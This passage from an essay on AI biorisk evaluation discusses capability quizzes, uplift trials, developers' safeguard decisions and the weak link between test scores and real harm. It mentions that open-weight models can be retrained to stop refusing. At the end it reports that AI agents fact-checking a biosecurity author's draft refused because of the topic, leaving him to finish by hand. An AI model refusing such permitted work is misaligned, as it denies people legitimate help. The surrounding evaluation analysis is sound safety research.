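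OpenAI reasoned differently about its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes its explanation. OpenAI accepted that the models could help experts with the operational planning for reproducing a known biological threat. It still rated the risk as limited, because the models gave experts no new knowledge and couldn't replace the hands-on laboratory skills that non-experts lack.

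When applied to non-experts, this argument relies on what the user can't do, so a model could answer every question on a written test correctly without weakening it. Active Site's trial later gave the argument only partial support, because bad plans, as well as a lack of manual skill, held the novices back.

In principle, low quiz scores can still suggest that a reasoning model would provide little uplift, but the leading models no longer score low. Developers can still make a similar argument for their less capable models. In 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological or chemical weapons.

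### Declining to rule danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Claude Opus 4 could do this. In the passage that Ho and Berg quote, it called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" after continued improvements in the model's knowledge and capabilities.

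OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High the following month, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

A developer can justify this kind of decision without believing that the model is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that the model would enable serious harm without safeguards, *H* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

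pH > C, or p > C/H.

If *H* is 100 times *C*, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify adding the safeguards. In the invented example from the theory section, the chance of danger after a high quiz score was always above 20%, even once most harmless models could pass too. A developer with a 1% cut-off would therefore add the safeguards after any high score.

The argument for safeguards therefore requires only that a high score leave the developer unable to rule out harm, not that the score predict harm. This premise is easy to defend for reasoning models. However, a saturated quiz then has almost no effect on the decision, because the developer would have added the safeguards without it.

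It is also unclear what evidence would allow a developer to remove them. Anthropic called its step provisional, but a leading model is now very unlikely to score low on a quiz, and even a laboratory trial as large as Active Site's could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate.

### Arguing from comparison

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. Some argue instead that a new model adds no risk beyond that of models already available. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes this case for Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model for writing and analysing code. Meta compared CWM with three open models, only one of which, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model.

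| Test (% correct) | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 |
| VCT, text only | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

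Meta concludes that CWM performs at or below the level of the other models, and so is unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. Its reasoning is that attackers gain nothing from a new model if they can already download one that is at least as good. This argument is easier to defend than one that tries to measure danger directly, because the tests only have to rank the models correctly, and no particular score has to correspond to a particular level of harm. For example, CWM scored about as well as expert virologists on VCT, and this did not change Meta's conclusion.

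But the quiz and the open-ended test rank these models differently. CWM has the lowest score on every test in the table except BioLP-Bench, the only one that requires a model to write its own answer. CWM beat Qwen3-Coder by about five points on BioLP-Bench but scored about five points lower on WMDP's biology section. CWM can reason before it answers, but Meta found that it did best on these tests without its usual instruction to reason, which makes it hard to know how much reasoning contributed.

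Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are a clearer example. They scored nearly the same on WMDP's biology section, but gpt-oss-120b led by 13 points on VCT and by 9 on BioLP-Bench. This is consistent with WMDP understating the reasoning model's troubleshooting ability. The two models also differ in size and training data, so one pair can't establish the cause. But models with equal quiz scores can differ in troubleshooting ability, and a developer who compared them on WMDP alone could easily miss the difference.

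Meta's own conclusion is better supported because Meta used many tests, and gpt-oss-120b beat CWM on all of those in the table. Still, Meta gave CWM no agentic tasks in biology, apart from two sets of questions that it also ran with tools. It also didn't test what CWM could do after being retrained for harmful purposes, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. But one skilled person could retrain an open-weight model and share the result with everyone else.

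A comparison also depends on which other models are available, and that changes quickly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's first open-weight model with 12 others. The best model in Meta's comparison scored 48.1% on the Human Pathogen test. In Reflection AI's comparison, the worst model scored 48.3% and the best, Beam, scored 61%. The two companies may have used different editions of the test, but the standard of being no worse than comparable open models permits much more than it used to.

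Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it did not materially add to the threat from comparable open models. Beam's first place on the Human Pathogen test is weak evidence against this rating, because four other models scored within a point of it. Beam came joint third on the text-only part of VCT-v2 but eleventh out of 13 on both of the agentic DNA-design tasks. Each task had only ten DNA sequences, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Still, the virology and pathogen scores alone would have suggested a much stronger agent.

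Reflection AI describes VCT as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, and writes that it does not measure "end-to-end biological misuse capability". It similarly says that a higher score on WMDP's chemistry section doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

A lower score on that section doesn't demonstrate much either, because of how Reflection AI ran it. The software showed the model a question and four options, then recorded which letter the model rated most probable as the next word. Beam is a reasoning model, but this method didn't let it reason before answering. Its 62.4% may therefore understate what a user would get from it, especially on questions that involve a calculation. The other models were tested under the same restriction, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it could still miss a large difference in how much reasoning helps each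 model. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit of what the models can do.

Reflection AI also ran a keyboard trial in which 20 people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical virology project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, although Beam had scored slightly higher on VCT-v2. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

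Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The many zero scores suggest that most beginners got little help, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift directly. The outlier also matters more than its effect on the average suggests, because even a few successful people could cause great harm. One such result among ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

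### What developers measure now

Open-weight developers still have a good reason to use the quizzes, because they argue by comparing their models with other companies' models and need tests that are easy to run on both. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their leading models as able to help novices, so another high quiz score would not change their decisions. Their newest tests measure abilities that would help experts, and their latest documents also cover safeguards in some detail.

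In 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while one with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

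Anthropic no longer argues that its best models can't help a novice, only that they can't replace a top expert. It is becoming less sure of this. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The evidence for the CB-2 decision comes largely from exercises with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Specialists used the model for a research task on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10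 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model misjudged how new its ideas were and which technical details were important.

The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the other, which looks like a large advance, but the low feasibility scores suggest that the plans still wouldn't work. The estimate of time saved is also fairly uncertain, because graders had to imagine how the same people would have done without AI.

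Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide that it had. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can describe each new result as a modest improvement on the last.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence, raises the issue of Anthropic's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations. The reviewers found that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. Exercises with experts are closer to real use than a quiz, but outsiders can't easily repeat them, and they are too slow to run on every new version.

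OpenAI has also moved towards testing for expert abilities. Turner quotes two additions to the GPT-6.2 system card, including EUREKA-Bench, in which the model develops a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on data the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. This makes it harder for a model to do well by repeating a standard method or by proposing something original that doesn't work.

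For the other addition, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at combining known biological concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could help an attacker. That seems reasonable, but readers can't inspect the exercise and have to trust the two experts' judgement.

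Both companies also rely heavily on safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic also compares models, though for a different purpose from Meta's. It judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and used this to decide which protections Opus 5 needed.

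Once a developer relies on safeguards, testers have to check whether those safeguards work. SecureBio's BioTIER test contains dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the dangerous requests and answered 99% of the harmless ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the dangerous ones. Beam refused about 65%, but this is less reassuring because Beam is an open-weight model, which users can retrain to stop refusing.

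### What can a test prove?

Ho and Berg conclude that existing tests are not strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to develop a biological weapon. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out. These views are consistent, since justifying a precaution takes much less evidence than showing that a model is dangerous.

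A sceptic could reply that this standard is too easy to meet, because almost any serious harm is hard to rule out. Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim there is a risk, quoting Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They reviewed the research in 2024 and found that it was at an early stage and often speculative, and that the available evidence did not support the claim that language models posed an immediate biological risk. One company, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of the trials they examined.

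Peppin and colleagues argue that researchers should study the whole chain of steps an attack requires, including access to materials, specialised skills and a laboratory. A language model may make information easier to find, but an attack could remain very unlikely if the later steps are hard. They want clearer accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, and realistic experiments with proper controls to test those accounts. They also stress that dismissing the risk from future models would be irresponsible.

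Their argument about the chain is sound, but difficult later steps can make an attack unlikely without necessarily cancelling the uplift from AI. Suppose that an attempt has four steps, and that someone who reaches a step has a 10% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance at the first step to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. The true increase would probably be smaller, because people who needed AI for the first step may be worse at the later ones.

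Peppin and colleagues also recommended concentrating on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. That distinction has become less useful since general-purpose coding agents rebuilt a published protein-design tool. Their request for realistic studies has held up much better. Active Site's trial was the kind of study they had requested, and its main result did not contradict their doubts.

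SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends testing while accepting many of these criticisms. It ranks evidence in four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests of models, real-world uplift studies, and actual attacks or near misses. Tests are better evidence than theory but weaker than uplift studies, much as experiments on cells rank between a theory about a drug and a trial in patients. SecureBio thinks that people who dismiss tests altogether are asking for evidence that nobody could produce as fast as developers release models.

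SecureBio, which builds such tests, says the link between test performance and potential harm is poorly understood. It also warns that a steady rise in scores could hide a sudden rise in usefulness, as happened when coding agents became good enough for everyday work. It agrees that a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

The cost argument is weaker for creating tests than for running them. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Righetti's estimate for LAB-Bench was higher than the cost of Active Site's whole trial. The big saving comes afterwards, because testers can run a finished test on every new model for a fraction of the original price, but this is only worthwhile if the test predicts something useful.

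To find out whether it does, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use an easily measured immune response to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would turn the points where AI helped or failed people in a trial into test questions, as Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggested. In the yeast example, many students might fail because the model's replies never include a request to see the gel. Testers could then give every new model the same vague question and check whether its reply includes that request.

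This is a good answer to critics who say tests are unconnected to real outcomes, but so far it is mostly a plan. Immune responses became useful to vaccine researchers only after they had compared them with actual infection rates. Active Site's trial is the only uplift study that SecureBio considers large enough. One trial can reveal many mistakes to turn into questions, but researchers would need more trials to learn whether a model that stops making those mistakes helps more people finish the task.

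*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity tests measure and how far they are from estimating real-world risk. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, asked a group of AI agents to check his draft's facts and statistics against the papers he had cited. This worked well at first, but then nearly every model he tried began refusing because of the subject matter, and he had to finish the checking by hand.
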